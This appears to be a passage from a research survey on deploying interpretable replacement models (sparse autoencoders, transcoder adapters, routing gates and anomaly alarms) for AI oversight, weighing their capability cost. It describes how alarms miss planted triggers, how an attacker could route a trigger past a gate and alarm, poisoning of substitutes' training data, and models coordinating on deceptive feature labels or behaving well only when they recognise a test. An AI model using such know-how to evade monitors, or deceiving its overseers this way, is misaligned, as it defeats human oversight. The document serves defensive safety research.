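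Interference can also hide a concept before the cut. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives an example in which two concepts have true strengths of 1.0 and 0.8, but the SAE outputs 0.2 and 0. A network could produce these numbers by storing the two concepts as opposite directions along one axis. The activation would then contain only $1.0 - 0.8 = 0.2$, which the SAE would attribute to the first concept. The later layers couldn't have distinguished the two concepts from that axis either, so the guarantee holds. The feature list includes every signal that passed to those layers, but it can omit concepts that were present in the text.

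### Safety behaviour in the discarded part

The remainder may contain part of the computation behind behaviours that developers trained in on purpose. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests and to admit ignorance, but an SAE's training loss doesn't prioritise those behaviours. In the scrambled malware request, the signal that triggered the refusal passed mostly through error nodes. A replacement without those nodes might fail to refuse. It might also fail to understand the request, in which case no harm would follow, but an operator can't know which without testing.

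Many public SAEs make this worse because researchers trained them on a base model, before the training that turns it into an assistant. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) applied an SAE of this kind to the assistant version. The SAE captured refusal well, with seven corresponding features, including hedging, official-sounding politeness and apology. Only one of the seven produced the opening word that had the causal effect, so a replacement in which that feature narrowly missed selection might sound apologetic and then comply. The SAE had no marker for confabulation, where a model makes up an answer it doesn't know.

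A behaviour that depends on one strong direction, as refusal seems to in these small models, has a good chance of surviving the replacement. A general tendency towards caution or honesty would lose most of its strength at a sparse bottleneck if the network spreads it over hundreds of directions. This is speculation about real models, but a developer could test it by comparing the original and the replacement on both kinds of behaviour.

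Average loss won't reveal the damage, because replies to harmful requests make up so few of the tokens. The operator can't rely on the original model's safety results, so the replacement needs the same refusal tests and attempted jailbreaks as any new model.

### Trusting the substitute

A deployed replacement model runs on an SAE or transcoder, which is itself a trained network, often with billions of weights. Its parts are simpler than the ones it replaces. Each transcoder feature reads one direction, applies a threshold and writes one direction, so a long computation can't be hidden inside a single feature. But there are a great many features, and the people who train them are another possible source of failure.

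In Olah's toy model, the original model was perfect, and the transcoder learned an unwanted feature only because a point was repeated in its training data. Someone who inserted a passage many times into a transcoder's training data might likewise get it to learn a feature for that passage, and no test of the original model would reveal the problem. The operator should therefore protect the replacement's training data as carefully as the original model's. It would also help to train a second replacement on different data and compare the text the two produce. Comparing their feature lists would be less useful because most features vary between training runs anyway.

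The labels have to come from a trustworthy source too. Kim and colleagues cite work in which language models coordinated to produce deceptive labels for features. If the models that write and score the labels are both closely related to the system under oversight, a good score is weak evidence. An operator can use models from other developers and have people check a random sample of features, including some that scored well, since those were mainly where experts did better than the scores in Kim and colleagues' study.

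## Replacing only some of the computation or serving only some inputs

A developer who can't accept the capability loss of a full replacement can replace only the part of the network that fine-tuning changed, send the replacement only the requests it handles well, or serve the original and use a substitute to raise alarms. These options keep more capability because some of the original computation still runs, but a hidden mechanism in that computation can still affect the output.

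### Replacing only what fine-tuning changed

Companies usually make a reasoning model by fine-tuning a base model, or training it further. The change that fine-tuning makes to an MLP should be easier to copy than the whole MLP. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Nathan Hu and colleagues copy the change from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base model, to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version fine-tuned on a larger model's written-out reasoning.

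Their replacement keeps the reasoning model's attention. In each layer it runs the base model's MLP and adds the output of a small transcoder $T$, called an adapter:

$$h' = h + \text{Attn}_{\text{reasoning}}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(h') + T(h')$$

$$T(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

So $T$ only has to approximate the difference between the two models' MLPs. It has 8,192 features in each of the 28 layers, about 229,000 in total. The five versions that Hu and colleagues trained average between 0.1 and 10 active features per layer on each token. Substitutes that reproduce a whole MLP typically need 20 to 200.

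Each layer receives activations that earlier adapters have already altered, so errors propagate as they would in deployment. Hu and colleagues trained the adapters on 50,000 reasoning transcripts, about 380 million tokens, and left all other weights fixed. The training loss was

$$KL(y, \hat{y}) + \sum_{\ell} \frac{\|\hat{h}_\ell - h_\ell\|^2}{\|h_\ell\|^2} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{bridge}} + \lambda \sum_{\ell, i} \|W^{\ell}_{\text{dec},i}\|\, a^{\ell}_i$$

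where $y$ and $h_\ell$ are the reasoning model's output and activations, and $\hat{y}$ and $\hat{h}_\ell$ are the replacement's. The last term penalises active features. The bridging loss covers runs that start in one model and finish in the other:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bridge}} = \sum_{\ell} \Big[ KL\big(y,\ M_{>\ell}(\hat{h}_\ell)\big) + KL\big(y,\ \hat{M}_{>\ell}(h_\ell)\big) \Big]$$

$M_{>\ell}$ stands for the reasoning model's layers after layer $\ell$, and $\hat{M}_{>\ell}$ for the replacement's. The bridging loss discourages an adapter from leaving mistakes for later adapters to correct. With 28 layers there are $2^{28}$ ways to mix the two models, about 268 million, and the loss covers only those that switch between the models once. To save compute, each training step samples a single switching point.

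The table compares the adapters with two other models. The hybrid is the reasoning model with the base model's MLPs and no adapters, and it shows how much the changes to attention and embeddings achieve alone. The fine-tuned hybrid has ordinary MLPs trained on the same transcripts with no sparsity, so its performance is a rough upper limit for the adapters. The last column counts answers that got stuck in repetition.

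| Model | Tokens where its top choice differs from the reasoning model's | Answers that degenerate |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 28.5% | 31.6% |
| Adapters, 0.1 active features per layer | 13.6% | 12.0% |
| Adapters, 10 active features per layer | 9.2% | 3.3% |
| Fine-tuned hybrid | 8.5% | 1.2% |
| Reasoning model | 0% | 0.2% |

Hu and colleagues also had the models write complete answers to mathematics and science problems and graded the answers, which few studies of full replacements have done. The adapters typically recovered 50 to 90% of the accuracy that the reasoning model had gained over the base model. Answers written with the adapters were about as long as the reasoning model's, averaging around 13,000 tokens on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. At a 9.2% mismatch rate, the two models' most likely next tokens would differ about 1,200 times in a text of that length,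 so most mismatches evidently don't make an answer wrong.

The fine-tuned hybrid had a similar accuracy gap, so the cause is probably the training data rather than the sparse features. The training set was much smaller than the reasoning model's and came from a different model. The grading behind the accuracy figures was slightly lenient, because when an answer began repeating itself, the graders cut it off at that point and still looked for a solution in the earlier text.

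### Removing the features behind hesitation

Reasoning models often write "Wait" and then reconsider. Hu and colleagues traced this behavior to two groups of features, which together make up 2.4% of the adapters' features. The first group has 4,812 features that promote "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively", and the second has 811 features that are active mostly at fixed positions in the formatting around the prompt.

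Deleting the first group cut the rate of "wait" from 5.5 to 1.5 per 1,000 tokens, and deleting both groups cut it to 0.5. The average answer shrank from 7,800 tokens to 3,500. Accuracy stayed the same on three of the four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on AIME 2025. As a control, Hu and colleagues changed 50,000 randomly chosen features, and even this had a much smaller effect.

Editing the reasoning model directly was harder than editing the replacement, where an operator can delete a feature by setting its weights to zero. An extra adapter subtracted the unwanted features from the reasoning model, but at full strength it made the model's output incoherent, so the adapter's strength had to be halved.

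The experiment also left much of the model's computation unexplained. In one example, the model had just found the correct answer, 70, and its most likely next token was "Wait". The graph of influences contained no feature that checked the answer or expressed doubt. The features promoting "Wait" depended on very few other adapter features, and most of the remaining influence came from the input tokens through the base model. An overseer could see which features produced the word, but not what the base model had computed to activate them.

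The base model stays as opaque as before, and anything hidden in it from pretraining survives, as do the changes that fine-tuning made to attention and embeddings. Only the changes to the MLPs have to pass through features, and those features can still act by altering what the base MLPs receive. As usual, the labels also predict a feature's activity less well across its whole range than on its strongest examples. In a test where guessing scores 0.5, they scored 0.82 to 0.84 on the strongest examples but 0.69 to 0.73 on examples from the whole range.

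Adapters are most useful to a developer who trusts the base model but worries about the fine-tuning, perhaps because someone may have poisoned the data. If the poisoned behaviour is in the MLP changes and the adapters' own training text doesn't trigger it, the adapters are unlikely to learn it. One could test this by planting a trigger during fine-tuning and checking whether it still works in the replacement. Testing the hybrid too would show whether attention alone can produce the poisoned behaviour.

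This protection increases the computation needed to run the model, because the base MLPs still run in full and the adapters add about 1.6 billion weights.

### Choosing a model for each request

Another option is to run the replacement only on requests where it does well enough. Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026), in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, use a gate, a small classifier that reads the input and picks a model before either one runs. Let $f$ be the opaque model, $g$ the interpretable one and $y$ the true answer. The extra error from using $g$ is

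$$d(x, y) = |y - g(x)| - |y - f(x)|$$

They call an input safe if $d$ is at most a tolerance $\tau$. "Safe" means only that the interpretable model is accurate enough, so the guarantee does not cover hidden mechanisms.

The gate gives each input a score, and inputs that score at least $t$ go to the interpretable model. To choose $t$, Uddin and colleagues run both models on a set of held-out inputs with known answers. For each possible threshold, they count how many of the $n$ inputs above it are unsafe. A standard formula, the Clopper–Pearson bound, turns this count into an upper limit on the true rate. If none of 300 inputs is unsafe, for example, the true rate is below 0.76% with 90% confidence. They pick the lowest threshold whose limit is no higher than a chosen rate $\alpha$, and claim that

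$$\Pr\big(V(t) > \alpha\big) \le \delta$$

where $V(t)$ is the share of unsafe inputs among those sent to the interpretable model and $\delta$ is 10% in their tests. The claim covers any pair of models and any gate, provided that future inputs resemble the held-out ones.

The proof seems to have a gap. It relies on a rule that allows a series of tests without a correction for multiple testing if testing stops at the first failure. But the algorithm starts at the lowest threshold and continues past failures until one threshold passes, so it has many chances to accept a bad threshold by luck. An operator could avoid this by starting from a strict threshold and loosening it until a test fails.

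In the experiments, the unsafe share usually stayed within the limit of $\alpha = 20\%$, exceeding it in 12% of the cases where the gate sent anything to the interpretable model. It exceeded the limit in 21% of such cases with $\alpha$ at 10%, and in 36% with $\alpha$ at 5%. Uddin and colleagues attribute this to the small number of held-out inputs above strict thresholds, though the gap in the proof may contribute.

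All these experiments used tables of numbers. In the main experiment, the models predicted a neural network's accuracy from settings such as its learning rate, across 35 datasets. The opaque model was a random forest of 1,500 decision trees, and the interpretable one was a single tree. With $\alpha = 20\%$ and a tolerance of 2 units of extra error, the gate sent 66% of inputs to the single tree, and 12% of those were unsafe. With a tolerance of zero, it sent only 0.3% of inputs to the single tree, although 43% would have qualified. Uddin and colleagues got similar results with two other opaque models, XGBoost (another ensemble of trees) and a small neural network.

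The method needs only a yes-or-no label for each input, so it could work for language models if people or another model graded the answers. Uddin and colleagues suggest this but don't test it. A strict limit would demand a very good gate. If $\pi$ is the share of all inputs that are safe, the gate must accept safe inputs more often than unsafe ones by a factor of at least

$$\frac{(1-\pi)(1-\alpha)}{\pi\,\alpha}$$

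Suppose a replacement does well enough on 70% of requests, and the operator wants at most 1% of the requests sent to the replacement to get a worse answer. The gate must then accept suitable requests at about 42 times the rate it accepts unsuitable ones. If it accepted half of the suitable requests, it could accept only about one in 85 of the unsuitable ones. Telling the two apart can be difficult, because changing one word of a prompt can make a problem much harder.

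Routing by difficulty also conflicts with the reason for using a replacement. The original network, with none of its computation removed, would answer the hard requests, which may include those where oversight matters most. An attacker could add a difficult mathematics problem to a prompt so that it reached the original. An operator could instead route by risk, always using the replacement for requests that involve access to company servers, for example. This would keep the protection for risky requests, but the loss of capability would also affect those requests.

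### Certifying a model with one SAE

Before sending any requests to a replacement, an operator needs to know whether it predicts ordinary text well enough. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, propose a certificate for a model with one SAE spliced in. They run the SAE on calibration text and collect the pool of features that appear. On $N$ new passages of 32 tokens, they then measure the loss of the spliced model when it can use only that pool ($\hat{R}$), the average difference in loss between the original and the spliced model ($\hat{\epsilon}$), and how often new text needs a feature outside the pool ($\hat{\eta}$). With 95% confidence, the original's true average loss $R(M)$ is at most

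$$\hat{R} + \hat{\epsilon} + \Delta\,\hat{\eta} + \text{terms that shrink as } N \text{ grows}$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference in loss.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count the certificate as informative if this limit is below the loss from guessing evenly among all tokens, a very low bar. GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B all passed. For Llama, with an SAE near the end of the network and about 5,000 passages, the limit was 8.24 bits, compared with 16.97 for guessing. Testing the original model directly gives a tighter limit of 5.59 bits but provides no information about the SAE. An operator who runs the spliced model mainly needs a limit on that model's own loss, and an ordinary held-out test gives a limit of 6.51 bits.

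The comparison between layers is more informative. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B with an SAE at one layer at a time. In HellaSwag, the model must choose which of four endings fits a passage, and in PIQA, it must choose which of two solutions to an everyday problem is right. "Passages needed" is the first sample size at which a stricter version of the certificate became informative.

| SAE at layer | Top choice matches the original's | HellaSwag | PIQA | Passages needed |
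|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 63.4% | 80.4% | – |
| 4 | 0.8% | 27.3% | 48.7% | Never informative |
| 12 | 14.7% | 30.6% | 50.2% | Never informative |
| 20 | 36.2% | 44.1% | 63.5% | 450,000 |
| 24 | 46.6% | 54.1% | 73.6% | 150,000 |
| 30 | 67.0% | 58.2% | 76.2% | 10,000 |

With the SAE at layer 4, the model does little better than guessing. These results are far worse than Delisle and Tan's for the middle layer of the similar Llama-3.1-8B, where the splice raised the loss by only 0.089 nats. One likely reason is that Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept only 64 features active, to compare models at the same sparsity, while these SAEs normally keep 192. GPT-2's certificates varied much less between layers, so the pattern depends on the model and its SAEs.

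Layer 30 gives the best performance but probably the least insight, since Llama has only 32 layers and nearly all the computation happens before the SAE. In Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's example from layer 24, the next word should be "silent", and the strongest feature promotes "silent", "silence" and "quiet". An overseer who reads that feature learns what the model is about to write but very little about how it reached that word.

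In a side experiment at layer 30, they removed every feature that had appeared fewer than 50 times in 2.24 million tokens of calibration text, about 14% of the dictionary. The average loss barely changed, from 6.2064 to 6.2065 bits. Deleting rare features to disable hidden triggers would therefore probably do little harm on average, though the average could hide the loss of a rare skill.

The certificate can't replace the gate, because it covers the average loss on text like the sample, not the loss on a particular request. It was still informative when Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal replaced 15% of the tokens at random, but not on completely random text.

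### Serving the original with an alarm

An operator who wants to keep all the original's capability can serve every answer from the original and use a substitute to detect unusual activity. An alarm could go off when the SAE reconstructs an activation badly,

$$\frac{\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\|x\|^2} > \tau$$

or when the original and a replacement give very different predictions.

Either way, the reconstruction error $\varepsilon$ stays in the forward pass, so a mechanism hidden in it takes effect unless the alarm goes off and the operator stops the answer in time. Removing $\varepsilon$ completely would guarantee that the mechanism has no effect, even if nobody noticed it.

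The size of the error is also a poor guide to its effect. In the earlier made-up example, an error with 0.4% of the activation's squared length supplied a later neuron's entire input. Real SAEs often miss 10 to 30% of the variance on ordinary text, so an extra 0.4% would be indistinguishable from normal variation.

An alarm based on reconstruction error can also miss large anomalies. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) shows that autoencoders, the broader family that includes SAEs, can accurately reconstruct inputs far outside their training range, so some anomalies go undetected. An SAE could fail this way if a trigger raised an ordinary feature to 50 times its usual strength. The reconstruction might be nearly perfect, and the anomaly could then be detected only by checking the feature's strength.

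Comparing outputs has one advantage, which is that it measures whether the missing part changes the prediction. But the operator has to run both models on every request, and they often disagree for harmless reasons. Even the best transcoder adapters differed from the reasoning model on 9.2% of tokens.

The operator must also decide which model's token to use when the two disagree. If the operator always uses the replacement's, users get exactly the replacement's answer, even though the operator is running both models. To benefit from the original, the operator must sometimes use its token when the two disagree, and a hidden mechanism in the original can influence those tokens.

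### Tests of alarms

The closest test of an error-size alarm combines the error with a count of unusual features. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, define the score

$$F(x) = \sum_i z_i \log\Big(\frac{1}{p_i} - 1\Big) + \frac{\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{s}$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, $p_i$ is how often that feature is active in training, and dividing by $s$, the typical (median) error on the training text, puts the two parts on a similar scale. Strong activity in a rare feature raises the score. They trained a 25-million-parameter model on simple children's stories without typos, then added typos to half the words. The average score rose from 527.9 to 568.7, or about 8%. With typos in a fifth of the words, the scores overlapped heavily with those for clean text.

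Milder changes than that can also reduce accuracy substantially. In a separate experiment, Suresh and colleagues put typos in 5% of the words in multiple-choice questions, and Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. They also studied jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Of the 100 features most correlated with jailbreak success, successful jailbreaks activated 10.2 on average and failed ones activated 5.3. This signal comes from the features, not the size of the error, and some of the difference arises because the features were chosen for their correlation with success.

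*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) describes an alarm for image classifiers that does not use the error. It compares an image's features with the average features of the class that the classifier predicts. Its AUROC, the probability that it rates an unfamiliar image as more unusual than a familiar one, averaged 0.924 for one classifier and 0.896 for another across eight sets of unfamiliar images. Guessing would give 0.5. On the hardest set, the scores were only 0.726 and 0.643.

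Unfamiliar inputs are easier to detect than familiar-looking requests that activate a hidden behaviour. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested detectors on something closer to the second case. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 names and to use a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others. The detectors learned normal activity from easy questions with names from the first group, then had to detect when the model used the faulty rule on harder questions with new names.

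Johnston and colleagues tried many signals, including the number of SAE features that had never been active on trusted text. No detector worked across all models and tasks, even though the triggers were simple and nobody had tried to conceal them. The best average AUROC was 0.936 on Mistral but 0.791 on Llama, and those detectors could also learn from unlabelled test examples. On Llama, average scores were below 0.8 for every kind of question except arithmetic, and many were close to chance.

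A developer may be able to build a better alarm without an SAE. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) estimates how far the model's behaviour on an input can be traced to a set of trusted examples. It reports AUROCs above 0.98 for several kinds of planted trigger in language models, including cases where an attacker had disguised the model's internal activity and detectors that read activations failed. A developer who only wants an alarm should therefore compare an SAE with methods like this one.

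| Option | What runs | What stays unexplained | Capability kept | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder adapters | Base MLPs, fine-tuned attention and sparse adapters | The whole base model, and fine-tuning's changes to attention and embeddings | 50–90% of the accuracy gained by fine-tuning | Graded answers from one 7B model |
| Gate | The replacement on some requests, the original on the rest | All of the original on the requests it answers, and the replacement's unreplaced parts | Depends on the gate and the tolerance | Tables of numbers only |
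| Alarm | The original on every request, plus a substitute | All of the original | All of it, except answers stopped by false alarms | Mixed results on typos, images and planted behaviours |

An operator could combine a gate with an alarm by using the replacement for most requests and checking the original's answers to the rest. A hidden trigger would then succeed only if the gate sent the request containing it to the original and the alarm failed to flag the answer. An attacker who could test prompts against the system might still find one that meets both conditions.

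## Whether the oversight gained is worth the capability lost

A replacement model is best compared with an ordinary smaller or older model that answers equally well, rather than with the original, which a developer would naturally choose. Users who can manage with the replacement's weaker answers can also manage with the ordinary model's, and the ordinary model shows how much the same capability costs without the oversight.

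### An ordinary model of equal capability

With one sparse autoencoder (SAE) in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. An ordinary model with similar performance would therefore cost roughly a tenth as much to train as GPT-4. If that model is an older one, the developer already has it and knows which jailbreaks and failures users have found in it. To get the replacement, the developer must pay for the original's whole training run, train and label the interpretable substitutes, and then repeat the safety tests.

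The rival is as opaque as the original, so the replacement has to justify its extra cost by providing oversight that an opaque model can't. If the substitutes form a complete cut, the list of active features includes everything that reaches the later layers, and the operator can delete features that nobody understands. This advantage is limited because the experts in Kim and colleagues' study found good labels for only about half of an SAE's features.

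An older model may also be safer because it can do less. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025, describes alignment tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved, largely because it was good at recognising tests. When researchers at Anthropic subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. According to Google DeepMind, researchers had seen almost no such awareness before 2025. An older model would therefore probably lack this awareness, but a replacement built from a newer model could inherit it through its features.

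If someone has poisoned the training data to plant a trigger, a small model may learn it just as a large one does, in which case choosing the small model gives no protection. An interpretable replacement might fail to reproduce the trigger, or might represent it as a feature that people can inspect. The replacement therefore has its clearest advantage over a small model when the hidden behaviour is one that weak models can also learn.

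Two models with the same average loss can still behave differently. *Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets* (2026) proposes an audit for pruned networks, which developers make by removing weights from a finished model. The pruned network must first match the original's accuracy. The audit then separately compares how well each model's confidence matches its accuracy, how each responds to unfamiliar inputs, and what decisions other software would make from their confidence scores. The developer sets the acceptable differences in advance. The same audit could compare an interpretable replacement with an equally capable ordinary model, with added tests of refusal and honesty.

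### Converting lost compute into time

Lost compute is easier to judge as a delay. Suppose a replacement recovers a share $f$ of the original's pretraining compute, and the compute behind the best models grows by a factor $g$ each year. The replacement is then as far behind as

$$t = \frac{\ln(1/f)}{\ln g}$$

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. With $f = 0.1$ and $g = 5$, the delay is about 17 months. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the growth rate is four to six times a year, which puts the delay between 15 and 20 months.

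This counts only compute. Developers also find better algorithms and data, which reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. If that requirement falls by a factor $s$ each year, the frontier advances faster, and the same loss corresponds to less time:

$$t = \frac{\ln(1/f)}{\ln g + \ln s}$$

Estimates of $s$ vary a lot. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of about 3 to 4 and questions the reasoning behind them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay giving its author's own view, gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets 60 by tracking the least compute any model has needed to reach a given capability level.

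The table gives the delay assuming compute grows fivefold a year. The first row uses the best result from Bushnaq and colleagues' masked models, the second uses GPT-4's SAE, and the third is hypothetical.

| Pretraining compute recovered | Compute growth alone | With 3× software progress a year | With 10× software progress a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 10 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| 10% | 17 months | 10 months | 7 months |
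| 2% | 29 months | 17 months | 12 months |

A seven-month lag is about as large as the gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones, which anyone can download. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put that gap at six to seven months for cyber skills in October 2026. A company that served a replacement model with this lag would therefore be competing with models its customers could run themselves.

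Faster software progress shortens the delay, but it also reduces the compute needed to train an ordinary model that matches the replacement. If software progress is tenfold a year, a developer who can match the replacement today with 10% of the original's compute could do so a year later with 1%. The delay would be longer if growth in training compute slowed. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If training compute slowed to that rate, the same 10% would correspond to a delay of 30 months, counting only growth in compute. The formula also leaves out the time needed to train, label and test the substitutes after the original is finished.

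### Why the 10% may not hold for a frontier model

The 10% figure comes from one SAE at one layer of GPT-4, and replacing more of the network would lose more capability. Bushnaq and colleagues' figure of 8 to 27% comes from replacing most of a much smaller network, with four layers and 67 million parameters. Applying either figure to a frontier system requires knowing how the capability loss changes with scale.

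On the scaling curve used earlier, with its illustrative exponent of 0.15, a replacement that recovers 10% of the compute raises the removable part of the loss by 41%. Suppose the developer then trains a model with 100 times the compute, which halves the removable loss. If splicing in a new replacement again raises that loss by 41%, the new replacement also recovers 10%. But if splicing adds the same number of nats as before, the removable loss rises by 82%, and the new replacement recovers only about 2%.

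The available evidence is closer to the pessimistic case. In Delisle and Tan's nine models, the increase in loss from substituting one SAE showed no clear trend with model size. But their SAEs were small and briefly trained, and a developer who trained larger SAEs for longer as the model grew might do better.

Efficiency ratios from small experiments have misled people before, because the ratios can change with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older recurrent design. As Epoch AI recounts, the modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations and 26 times less at $3 \times 10^{16}$. Extrapolated to $10^{23}$, it would need over 20,000 times less. This last figure is very uncertain because the extrapolation covers at least five orders of magnitude, but the ratio had already quadrupled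 within the range of the experiments. Nobody has measured how the efficiency ratio between language models and their full replacements changes with scale.

Developers also add a great deal of capability to current models after pretraining, including through the reinforcement learning that teaches them to reason at length. A replacement might keep most of what the original learned from predicting text but lose much of its reasoning ability, and the share of pretraining compute recovered wouldn't show this loss.

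### The case for accepting a cost

Some people have hoped for an interpretable substitute that performs as well as the original network. Tegmark and Omohundro expected this of verified code, and Goh asked for no effect on final accuracy. With such a substitute, the developer would not have to give up capability for oversight. An early proposal, *Reverse engineering using interpretability*, is closer to the present situation. It suggests replacing components that people have reverse-engineered, retraining the rest of the network, and repeating the process. It also suggests adding a small uninterpretable network to regain performance, with a penalty that lets the developer choose how much unexplained computation to accept.

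*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a personal essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, argues for pursuing full understanding. It compares current methods to debugging by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which quickly exposes mistaken assumptions. Understanding why a safety method works should also help people predict when it will stop working, which matters if future systems differ a lot from today's.

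The essay acknowledges that this is a long way off. One test it proposes is whether a model's activations can be replaced with values predicted from written explanations without making the model worse. Paulo and Belrose ran a test of this kind with simulated features, and the results were poor. According to the essay, every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise.

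The essay's best evidence comes from models that researchers trained from scratch with very few connections, where about half a dozen neurons and attention channels can account for a simple behaviour. A 2022 explanation of a roughly similar behaviour in an ordinary model involved more than 1,500 attention channels (over two dozen heads with 64 channels each). Because the sparse model itself does the computing, there is no reconstruction error to discard. But the essay acknowledges that this approach cannot scale to frontier models, and a nearer goal is an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018.

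A commenter replied that full understanding is unattainable even in principle. To answer a question about a model with certainty, a person would have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates the answer, and the model has learned too much detail about the world for that. A replacement that forms a complete cut partly avoids this difficulty, because the operator can delete hidden structure in the reconstruction error without finding it. The person would still have to understand how the remaining features interact, and those features contain a lot of detail.

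Ayonrinde and Jaburi claim in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. This gives a philosophical basis for optimism, but even if the claim is true, the extracted explanation may be too long to use or may fail to reproduce much of the network's performance. In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Goodfire is also hopeful about understanding models, but its stated aim is to find problems in them and fix those problems with precise edits.

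### Doubts after tests on practical tasks

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help with the practical task of detecting harmful intent in a user's prompt. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The training prompts included some jailbreaks, and a harder test used different ones. The researchers also included harmless requests about harmful text, such as a request to repeat it in capital letters.

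A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activation's values, was nearly perfect even on the new jailbreaks. A probe using only one SAE feature couldn't fit the training prompts. A probe using about 20 features did well on prompts like those in training but distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues found that a linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction did significantly worse on the new jailbreaks than one trained on the original activation, so the reconstruction had lost information about harmful intent. In a replacement model, the later layers would receive only the reconstruction. The model might therefore fail to refuse some requests that the original would have refused, although Smith and colleagues didn't test this.

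Linear probes also make the ordinary alternative, an older model, more attractive. Adding a probe costs very little, and the probe can flag anything for which the developer has good examples. The replacement model therefore has to offer more than an older model with a probe. It still could, because a probe detects only what someone trained it to detect and leaves every hidden mechanism in place.

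Other tests of SAEs as detectors gave similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simple methods could match SAEs at finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) used ten SAE features to detect which name a model was about to predict. All ten were perfect on ordinary test prompts, but reading the model's output scores directly was also perfect.

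Editing, the other main benefit for an overseer, can also reduce capability. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that amplifying features for refusal made a model more resistant to jailbreaks but lowered its benchmark scores, even on safe inputs unrelated to refusal. An operator who made such an edit to a replacement model might lose capability from the edit as well as from the splice.

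Low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the features are real. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* generated artificial data from known features. Three of the four sparse autoencoder designs it tested recovered only 7 to 9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variance. A replacement could therefore perform reasonably well while using features that don't match the concepts the original network uses.

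Smith and colleagues deprioritized basic SAE research because of their own probe results and negative results from other teams around the same time. Later in 2025, Google DeepMind's team wrote that the approximation error "shows no signs of going away" and that it saw no sign of inherently interpretable models becoming cheap enough for the frontier. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* has since claimed a manageable cost for sparse training, but it remains unsettled whether the cost would be manageable for frontier models.

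The team also suggests, in a footnote, that networks contain some readable structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. If this is right, it counts against replacement, because a model that runs only the readable part will always lose some performance, and better dictionaries will recover it slowly.

### Using replacements only for study

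People who doubt that SAEs will transform oversight can still find them useful. Google DeepMind calls them a powerful tool for discovering things that nobody thought to look for, such as a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model. Ameisen and colleagues similarly built their replacement to trace how a model reaches an answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also discusses replacement models as a way to discover circuits. Users lose no capability in any of this work, because they still get the original model's answers.

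A substitute can be good enough for study but unsuitable for deployment. Wiblin, summarizing a 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, writes that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help if people combine it with other techniques. That would be a considerable success for a monitor running beside the original model. In a replacement, the later layers would not have access to the missed concepts, which they might need to finish the task.

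Google DeepMind wants interpretability researchers to measure progress on practical tasks and to try the simplest methods first. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that interpretability methods need extra machinery that competing methods don't, so the research that survives is whatever beats those competitors rather than whatever improves understanding. The objection has some force for basic research but less for a deployment decision, since users would bear the burden of the extra machinery.

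### Guarantees that cover every rewording

Averages and tests on chosen prompts can't rule out a bad response to some other wording. Ladner and Althoff, in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (September 2026), try to bound the difference between a substitute and the original over a whole set of inputs. They reword a sentence with synonyms, collect the resulting activations at one layer, and take the region $\mathcal{H}$ that contains these activations and everything between them. They call a transcoder $\delta$-equivalent to its MLP if

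$$\|\text{MLP}(h) - \text{TC}(h)\|_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \in \mathcal{H}$$

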